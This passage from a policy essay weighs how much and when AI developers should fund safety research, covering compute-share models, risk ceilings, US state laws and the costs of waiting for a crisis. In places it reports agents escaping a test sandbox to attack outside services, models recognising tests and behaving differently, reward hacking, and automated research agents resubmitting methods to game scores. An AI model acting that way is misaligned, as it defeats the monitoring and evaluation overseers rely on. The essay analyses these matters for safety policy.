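| 33.3% (a third of all compute) | 1.79 | 14.3% | 0.019 |
| 45% | 2.00 | 15.8% | 0.017 |

Doubling the rate of learning takes nine times the compute. An extra percentage point of compute does about two and a half times as much at a 5 percent share as at a third. A third may still be justified when the danger is great, since even slightly faster learning may then be worth a lot. But the last few points of a high minimum are the hardest to justify, and a company could reasonably ask what else that compute would have done.

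The square root is Gan's assumption and doesn't come from data. Returns could diminish more slowly if safety research involved many large experiments, or faster if a shortage of good researchers held it back.

### Customers or capability research

Suppose the regulator wants one more percentage point of compute for safety. If the company takes it from serving customers, new models still arrive on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If the compute comes from capability research, customers keep their service, but the takeoff period ends about three days later.

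The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each level with a dangerous model in use. Under Gan's assumptions, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the harm of the longer exposure. A point taken from capability research therefore reduces danger 25 percent more than a point taken from serving customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the point from serving customers would reduce danger more.

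Slowing capability research, however, also delays the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs compute for that research and can give it to customers. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so every month of delay keeps them waiting for much better service. In that case, Gan would take the compute for extra safety research from customers, because that does less harm than slowing capability research. If the freed chips can't be used to serve customers, for example because the company built them into training systems, then delay does customers little harm and capability research should give up compute too. The recommendation changes at the point where customers could use 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the takeoff period.

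The threshold also depends on how large a loss of services the regulator allows. Each further cut hurts customers more because they have less compute left. Once the allowed loss passes about 30 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use all the compute that the research would free.

The 63.5 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the value of service to customers grows with the square root of the amount, adjusted for quality. If the value levels off faster, as the fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, and a threshold above 100 means that capability research should always pay. If it levels off more slowly, the threshold falls to 43 percent and customers should pay even when they have no use for the freed compute. Gan also tried an assumption closer to short-run estimates of how demand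 for AI services responds to price, and got a threshold of 59,989 percent.

If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of the company's compute, losing a percentage point causes less delay, and research becomes the better source of compute in every case. Gan thinks Anthropic may be in this position because at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

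### Why early spending protects more

The timing of safety research matters about as much as its source. Gan first gave safety a constant share, paid for entirely by customers. Within the 11.5 percent limit, customers could fund a share of at most 14.8 percent, which lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Gan then let the share change over time at the same total cost to customers. With one change allowed, the best plan found put nearly 26 percent of compute into safety at first and returned to 5 percent about a third of the way through the gains in capability, lowering the probability to 52 percent. With twelve stages, the probability fell to 51 percent under a plan that began with more than a third of compute in safety and returned to 5 percent by the halfway point.

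Knowledge reduces the danger only in the months after the company gains it, so a finding helps much more in the first month than in the last, when almost no time remains for it to help. Customers also lose less when the company takes compute from them early. In the model, the company's stock of chips doubles every six months and its products keep improving, so a given percentage of its compute provides far less value to customers at the start than at the end.

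This is nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low safety minimum and raise it later. Gan assumes a regulator who, from the start, can perfectly tell safety research from capability research. A real regulator would have to learn how, and might waste much of a large early share before then.

Early spending also loses some of its advantage if safety researchers become more productive as AI improves. In Gan's model, their productivity has to rise more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff period before it can make sense to shift safety compute towards the end, relative to the compute customers get. A large rise is plausible if AI systems take over much of the research. Gan's baseline also assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models protects equally well against stronger ones. In one variation, early knowledge loses half of its protective value by the end, which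 weakens the case for spending early.

Larger sacrifices bring diminishing returns here too. If customers pay and the timing is right, giving up 11.5 percent of services lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, from 75 to 51 percent. Tripling the sacrifice lowers the probability by another 15 points, and then doubling it lowers the probability by only about 6 more.

### The assumptions behind both models

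Gan took both the 75 percent and the assumed value of safety research from an AI Futures Project example. In that example, a better-regulated path has a 40 percent risk, which Gan reads as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Under these assumptions, the best twelve-stage plan leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance would be 58 percent if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if it lowered the risk to 30 percent.

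Gan also ran the model from a starting risk of 25 percent, and the same kind of plan lowered it to 14 percent. This result doesn't independently support the first, because Gan scaled the danger down and kept the productivity of safety research the same, which guarantees that the plan removes just under half of the total danger in both cases.

If safety research works poorly, most of the benefit disappears. Gan tested a case where the research was a quarter as productive as in the baseline and the underlying dangers were unchanged. Full speed then led to catastrophe 97.9 percent of the time, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent reduced this only to 96.8 percent. In Jones's model, weak research is a reason to spend less. Gan's regulator makes a fixed sacrifice however well the research works, so the model can't show whether the 11.5 percent was worth giving up. It measures lost services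 on an index and doesn't give them a dollar value that could be weighed against the lives saved.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. Even if the algebra is correct, the inputs remain the main source of doubt.

Gan lists four measurements needed to test the model: how companies use their research compute, how much of their serving capacity customers use and how much stands idle, how fast capability improves, and how quickly particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. Companies could record the first two now if they labelled their computing jobs consistently. A company could also give similar capability projects different amounts of compute and measure how much having less slows them down. The result would replace one of the assumptions that most affect the funding threshold.

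Both models depend on how much safety research reduces danger, which is much harder to measure. A company could start with one narrow problem, such as catching a model that sabotages code. It could give one team 5 percent of its compute and a similar team 20 percent, then test how often sabotage gets past each team's monitoring tools. Under Gan's formula, the team with more compute should learn 1.5 times as fast. A few such trials would show whether returns diminish as steeply as a square root implies, at least for that problem.

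Better results on safety tests wouldn't show how much the chance of a catastrophe had fallen. Halving the rate of missed sabotage in a test might halve the real danger, or it might do almost nothing if a capable model recognises the test and behaves differently elsewhere. Until someone can narrow that range, a developer told to set spending by its expected benefit could defend almost any budget by choosing its own estimate of how well safety research works.

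## The case for regulating results instead of spending

A legislature can avoid arguing about budgets by limiting the risk itself. The developer then spends whatever it needs to stay under the limit, whether that is 2 percent of its research budget or 60 percent. People who prefer this approach object that a minimum spending share doesn't measure what safety work achieves.

Suppose a law makes a developer with a $1 billion research budget spend 5 percent of it on safety. One engineer spends a week cutting off internet access for the AI agents in training, which costs $10,000 and prevents most of the break-ins those agents would have attempted. Another team spends $50 million of compute on an evaluation that the model recognises as a test, so the results are worthless. The evaluation meets the whole minimum, while the engineer's week counts for 0.001 percent of the budget. If the safety team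 learns to run the same experiments at half the cost, the company has to find another $25 million of safety work to fund. All of this can happen without cheating, and a company that relabels product work as safety research could achieve even less safety.

Some protective measures aren't research, such as holding back a release, paying for a second model to watch the first, or giving up an efficient design because nobody can follow its reasoning. These measures wouldn't count toward a required share of research spending, but they would help a developer meet a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project thinks such a limit would even give companies a reason to agree on algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because the switch would lower each company's assessed risk.

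### A ceiling of about 1 percent a month

In the AI Futures version, the government would require frontier developers to give several outside assessors the same access employees have. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's operations over some future period lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below a ceiling. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could correct such a failure afterwards.

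The group illustrates this with the example that Gan borrowed, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of takeover, which the ceiling would lower to about 40 percent. With three frontier companies, according to the group, that means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. It gives no working, and its footnote to the figure only discusses how to define a takeover, but the number is easy to reproduce. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company runs the same independent risk r every month, then

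(1 − r)^54 = 1 − 0.40

and r is 0.94 percent. The same calculation for a 75 percent risk gives 2.5 percent a month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by a little less than two thirds.

The 18-month figure is the weak point, because a ceiling that slowed companies down would make the takeoff longer. An extra year would bring the total to 90 company-months, and a 1 percent ceiling would then allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total risk at 40 percent would require a ceiling of 0.57 percent. Two more companies would have the same effect as the extra year. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if the government adjusts it for the number of companies and the length of the dangerous period. The AI Futures Project expects the ceiling to vary, since the early months are probably less dangerous than the later ones.

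The group admits that even 1 percent a month is "enormously high" in one sense. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome could include human extinction. The ceiling is this high because the group bases it on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The US could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up. A company that met the ceiling would have done about as well as the competition allowed, but it would still be far from safe in the usual sense.

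### Turning a safety case into a number

A company would make its argument in a safety case. For example, a company that wanted a model to write the code for training the model's successor might argue that the model is unlikely to sabotage the code, that a monitor would catch most attempts, and that engineers could undo the damage from the rest. It would support each claim with test results.

An assessor must then turn these claims into a probability. One assessor might put the chance of an attempt in a given month at 10 percent, the chance that the monitor misses it at 20 percent, and the chance that the damage is irreversible at 5 percent. Multiplying the three gives 0.1 percent, a tenth of the ceiling. A second assessor, using the same evidence, might reason that a capable model would try only if it expected to get past the monitor, and would then hide the damage. Raising the last two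 figures to 100 and 50 percent gives 5 percent a month, five times the ceiling.

If a third assessor says 1 percent, the average is about 2 percent and the company fails. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.55 percent and the company passes comfortably. The company would have a strong reason to get that assessor replaced or given less weight.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about its own proposal, which depends on competent assessors who make accurate estimates. The group thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand pressure from companies. It also worries that a badly run ceiling could crowd out rules that are harder to game. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, already assesses risk with information from many of the companies, but the risk report the AI Futures Project cites doesn't contain the numerical estimates a ceiling would need.

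The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If the definition requires a billion deaths, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before it is met. An earlier threshold, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but vaguer, and may be harder to agree on.

A ceiling on near-term risk gives companies little reason to pay for slow research. A five-year study of how models form goals won't lower next month's risk estimate, so a company close to the ceiling would buy more monitoring instead. A company may also stay under the ceiling while a rival steals its model and runs it with fewer precautions, because a monthly assessment of the company would probably miss most of that risk. These are good reasons to start with simpler rules, as the group plans to do.

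### What current rules require

As of December 2026, the main American rules mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and to do what they wrote. They don't set a minimum share of research budgets for safety or a ceiling on risk.

California's law, *California SB 53* (2025), came first. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. But developers set their own thresholds for when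 a model counts as dangerous, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same content. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act's final amendments in March 2026. Illinois went further in July, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois law's starting dates.

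| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
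| Maximum level of risk | None | None | None |
| Safety share | Neither set nor disclosed | Neither set nor disclosed | Neither set nor disclosed |

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. That addresses some of the pressure that worries the AI Futures Project. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has working internal controls, and doesn't have to estimate how dangerous its models are, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass.

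All three states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, which range from cybersecurity to internal governance but don't include budgets. A developer that wrote a safety share into its framework would probably be bound by it, because all three laws penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks. However, it could still change the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small for a company like Anthropic, which spent $1 million on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026.

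The reporting duties also have gaps. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a near miss like this can fall outside the definition.

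The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the act with the California and New York laws and lists what such rules commonly require. The list includes transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports, but not spending a set share of the budget on safety.

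The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary, single-page agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Six companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't include a spending figure or a maximum level of risk, though they state that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

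### Publishing the share without a minimum

A law could also make developers publish the share of their research budgets spent on safety but let them choose how large it is. Legislators wouldn't have to justify a required share, and a developer with a cheap, effective safety programme could explain why its share was low. Employees, investors and customers could compare companies. A few years of figures would show whether the share was falling as research budgets grew, which legislators would need to consider if they later set a minimum.

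The AI Futures Project suggests that companies share their compute allocation with the public or with outside assessors. It doubts that many will do so voluntarily, because disclosure isn't in their competitive interest, and says the government could encourage or require it. The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, and considers the commercial objections manageable. But it opposes a legal mandate for this information and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management. Its suggested breakdown separates several kinds of training, other research and commercial use, but has no line for safety. Safety research would be spread among these categories, so readers couldn't work out its share.

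New York and Illinois may be able to require developers to report a safety share without passing a new law. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) lets the responsible office consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. In Illinois, developers must file a yearly disclosure statement containing all the information the state's emergency management agency requires. A developer could object that the Illinois act otherwise lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for that statement. New York's broader wording therefore looks like the safer basis.

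California already bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, a ban that might cover an inflated safety share. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and without an official definition of safety research, a generous count would often qualify for that exemption. The definition would therefore matter more than the duty to publish. Even an accurate figure wouldn't remove the competitive pressure on developers.

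### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Supporters of a minimum share reply, with good reason, that nobody can yet measure results well enough to regulate them. The research that would make such measurement possible is part of what they want developers to fund.

Some of the best evidence for regulating results instead of spending comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law with evaluations, audits and incident reports, and none of the law's seven basic requirements concerns spending. The company thinks AI that speeds up its own development may be the most consequential safety issue of the decade, but concedes that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it". Khan (2026), in a critique of the proposal written for the Institute for Security + Technology and also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds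 that loss of control has no accepted measure either. Even for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testing is further along, she finds no agreed methods. Her main worry is that Congress could override state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, before the federal tests exist, leaving developers subject to neither for a time.

The reply supports spending on measurement, but not necessarily a third of all research budgets. Governments could pay for much of the measurement. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic spent more than that on compute every two days in the first half of 2026. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, Khan thinks the government might also do the job faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors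 could.

The effect of poor measurement depends on who has the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal evaluator couldn't block a release, and if it ran out of time the developer could go ahead without penalty, so a lack of evidence would favour release. Anthropic's rival proposal, as Khan describes it, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, which only helps against dangers that someone knows how to test for. If developers had to demonstrate safety first, as Bengio asked in 2023, a lack of evidence would count against them, and they would have to fund the missing research even without a required minimum share. But a government that applied this strictly today might have to stop every frontier developer because there is no accepted test. Supporters of a minimum can reasonably doubt that any government would do that, and prefer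 a rule that funds the research in the meantime.

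## Funding safety research before a crisis or after one

Minimum shares, cost-benefit rules and risk ceilings do not specify when to fund safety research. A government can fund it now, while the worst harms are still forecasts, or wait until an accident shows which research is needed. Waiting saves money if no accident happens.

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and the crisis it prepares for has a 10 percent chance of happening. A government that funds it early spends $1 billion for certain, while one that pays only after a crisis spends $100 million on average. Waiting therefore saves $900 million on average. Early spending is the better choice only if, when the crisis comes, it prevents at least $9 billion more damage than late spending would, which depends heavily on how much late research can still achieve.

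### What money can't speed up

A laboratory with a bigger budget can hire more engineers and run more short experiments in parallel. It can do much less to speed up experiments that each depend on the result of the last. Training a new researcher also takes years, whatever the salary.

Bengio and colleagues point out that governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they think decades could be too long for AI. They argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, though they don't estimate the consequences of either.

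Their claim is most convincing for harm that nobody can undo. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer can withdraw it, study the failure and release a better version. If an AI system has copied itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do, the developer may have nothing left to withdraw. In the $1 billion example, late research would then prevent none of the damage, while early research would prevent $9 billion of it and so pay for itself. Gan's model favours early spending for a related reason, since a finding can protect people only after researchers have made it.

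Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have come to depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

A hospital that adopts an AI system for prescriptions can drop it in the first month. Ten years later, the staff who knew the old procedure have retired and the hospital has built its records around the system. If researchers then discover that the system hides its mistakes, the hospital can't simply switch it off. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, because organisations that keep paying people to check AI decisions may lose out to those that don't.

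The Collingridge dilemma doesn't settle the question in favour of early funding, because a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve this problem and recommended decisions that people could easily reverse. Following his advice, some of the first money should go to keeping AI systems easy to correct, such as by developing reliable shutdown procedures and retaining people who can do the work without AI.

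### The case for waiting

Early safety research may study the wrong systems but still identify problems that appear in later ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 research agenda, used an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. The systems that worry people most today are language models that write code and use computers, and a technique designed for that robot might not work on them. But the agenda also covered reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and language models now do this regularly.

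People who want evidence first also object to imposing costs for a danger that nobody has measured. Existing measurements can conflict. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests suggest its recent Mythos models put AI capability on a faster trend. Independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A government that moved a large part of research budgets because of Anthropic's result might have misread the trend.

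Gathering evidence takes money, however, and Fist and colleagues describe both the automation of AI research and its risks as understudied. A consistent evidence-first position therefore seems to support paying for measurement early and holding back money for remedies until the evidence is in. This works less well for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because decisive evidence might not arrive until it happens.

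Research on present harms also competes for the same money. A public funder with $50 million could study discrimination by hiring software, which affects people now, or the chance that a future model escapes human control. Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions, so investment in one can help with the other. Recent experiments offer some support, since the same automated procedure reduced social bias and privacy violations as well as deception and power-seeking. Even with a shared method, the funder still has to decide which failures to test for, because $50 million won't cover them all.

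### Whether AI will do the research cheaply

A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon do safety research for far less than people charge, and those experiments are also the best evidence for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this through a fellowship programme at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make models behave as their developers intend, and an automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that does some of this work.

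Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and reuse their code.

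The score on each test was the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

score = (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 percent on a test would score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. If a method left any test at or below its original result, its overall score was zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions were disqualified, and the monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data.

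The agents found methods that worked for each of the ten failures, and the leading method for each also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further trials still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports in its summary that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. This exaggerates the difference because the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

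The contest was also uneven. The humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips they use for training, while one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

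A smaller trial came closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best result closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

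An earlier experiment is a reason for caution. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to get a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. Two human researchers had achieved 23 percent of the possible improvement in a week. The agents achieved 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant gain.

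### What automated researchers still need

The agents in the August study depended on tests that human researchers had built. They worked to improve scores on public benchmarks, and the team checked their work with Petri, a 2025 auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for it, and the agents would have no score to improve. Some of the saving from waiting is therefore possible only because somebody paid for tests earlier.

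Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each trial took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. More agents would help only up to a point, because later attempts build on earlier results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could fall behind capability research for this reason.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more concerned, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), about work that no benchmark can score. They point out that safety researchers eventually have to judge whether the next model is safe enough to use. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they have to infer it from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and human experts often make bad inferences of this kind.

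Training an agent on human approval could make such errors harder to find, because the agent learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and may keep making the others. It may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An agent could make all of these mistakes without wanting to sabotage the research.

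Combining the results is also a problem because the studies may share errors. Suppose two checks each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. The model gets past both 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if one blind spot causes both errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated researchers to share more blind spots than human researchers do, because copies of the same model have the same training. A funder could pay for a thousand cheap studies and get much less evidence than if their errors were independent.

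The monitors in the August study also caught deliberate cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a method the team reported. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but a later model might.

It probably makes sense for funders to delay some safety research and fund the rest now. Automation is likely to make it much cheaper to fix failures that already have good tests, so a large programme of human work on them could look wasteful in two years. Tests, and ways of checking research that no test can score, are worth funding now because automated researchers will need them. Automation will also speed up capability research, where results are easier to score, so models may be considerably more dangerous by the time safety research is cheap.

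### What voters reward

Governments face the same choice with floods, storms and earthquakes, and the United States has mostly paid afterwards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether voters' behavior helps explain this. They compared federal disaster spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual politics wouldn't distort the result, and adjusted for national swings.

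Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars.

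The neglected spending seems to have been worth far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that 1 percent more preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra preparedness cost $6.7 million, which gives

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar

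Flood defences last longer than one election cycle. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, Healy and Malhotra estimate the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from about $3 to $27. They acknowledge that this is an average, and that the next dollar would prevent less damage if governments fund the most urgent projects first.

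In counties where disaster damage rose, relief spending rose too, but preparedness spending didn't detectably change. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Safety research has only shared benefits, so it probably has the same political weakness as flood protection.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior*, which concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information or have misconceptions, not because they haven't experienced disasters. If the same is true of AI, a clear account of what the money would buy might increase safety budgets more than an accident would.

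The comparison with AI has limits. Healy and Malhotra could study decades of storm damage because storms recur, but nobody has such a record for the worst AI harms. Voters also don't choose the executives who set most AI research budgets.

### How pandemic money rose and fell

A crisis sometimes brings money for preparation, but the money may not last. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress expanded preparedness grants to state health departments and created a new programme for hospitals. In fiscal year 2003, the US health department gave states, territories and some large cities $1.4 billion for both purposes (HHS 2003).

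The grant to health departments was $735 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable to the $1.4 billion, which also covered hospitals. Health departments received about 62 percent of the money in the first six jurisdictions on the 2003 list. If the split was similar in the rest of the country, they received about $870 million in total. By that estimate, the grant has fallen by about 15 percent before inflation and by roughly half after it.

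Even Covid-19 didn't bring the grant back to its 2003 level. The president's proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have cut it by a further 52 percent, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools, but Congress kept it level. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for this kind of spending, wants $1 billion for 2027.

*Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), a release from the same group, attributes the damage to workforce cuts and interrupted funding in 2025 and 2026, on top of decades of low spending. A health department that has lost its experienced epidemiologists can't replace them in the week an outbreak begins, even with emergency money.

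Supporters of waiting for a crisis can fairly say that funding came quickly after 2001. Its later decline is a problem for both sides, because public funding that begins before a crisis can also fade unless a law protects it, and a future legislature can change that law.

### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had accessed outside computer systems without permission. The companies responded within weeks. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in September it stopped more of its training until it could add safeguards. Anthropic began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Both companies promised to invest more in safety.

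Governments offered more rules than money, and neither the White House accord nor the state laws passed in 2026 set a research budget. If Congress gave the federal AI evaluation centre the budget the Institute for Progress wants, part of it could subsidise computing for companies' alignment teams.

The people who changed jobs could build on earlier work. By 2023 researchers were testing ways to monitor models that might be working against their developers. Petri followed in 2025, and in April 2026 another group published a benchmark for detecting sabotage in AI research code. But the monitoring research that existed before the incidents didn't prevent them. Developers may have spent too little on it or been slow to use it.

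The episode gives some support to both sides. As supporters of waiting would expect, a real failure showed which weaknesses mattered, and the companies quickly found people to work on them. They could do so partly because the damage was limited and some of the methods already existed. Some of the failures were also in ordinary security. Keeping a test agent off the internet takes careful engineering more than new science, so a larger research budget might not have helped. It is too early to tell whether the new staff and money will stay. The peak in funding after the 2001 attacks would also have looked permanent at the time.

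### Thresholds agreed in advance

A government can also decide now what it will do later. The Institute for Progress's main proposal on the subject, by Fist and colleagues, would start by identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe and irreversible harm. Officials would then set a threshold for each kind. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and researchers out of that work and into safety research, defences for society or products for customers.

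Suppose the threshold is that a company's internal models improve as much in a month as they used to in a year. The company divides its budget as it likes until it crosses that threshold. By then, there is a plan for which researchers and chips to move and how to keep the business viable in the meantime. The federal evaluation centre would write the guidelines in advance, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and outside evaluators.

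Fist and colleagues think thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, because the camps disagree partly about what will happen. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research so much give up little by agreeing to act if it does, while those who expect it next year get a plan in time. Fist and colleagues also fear what governments might do without a plan, such as banning new data centres in response to public anger.

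Under the plan, crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider moving resources, but the move wouldn't be automatic. Its authors don't expect anyone to follow the guidelines exactly, and they don't claim that today's automation already justifies moving resources. Bengio and colleagues instead want strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a given capability and relax if progress slows.

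Safety research might also get nothing when a company crosses the threshold. Serving customers is one of the approved uses, and it earns money, so a company allowed to choose would probably send much of the freed computing there. That would slow the dangerous work without adding to knowledge about safety. A government that wanted more safety research would have to specify how much of the freed computing must go to it.

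Timing is the other difficulty because, as Fist and colleagues admit, an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning. If models were gaining what used to be a year's worth of capability every month, a regulator that took three months to confirm it would be three years' worth of progress behind. Companies would also need researchers ready to use the extra computing.

The paper deals with this partly by recommending some early spending on a larger budget for the evaluation centre, research on ways to verify what AI developers are doing, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. It selects these because they would be useful even if the feared acceleration never came. Funding readiness early and making the rest conditional seems a reasonable answer to uncertainty, as long as somebody can measure the threshold.

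### What each side would accept as proof

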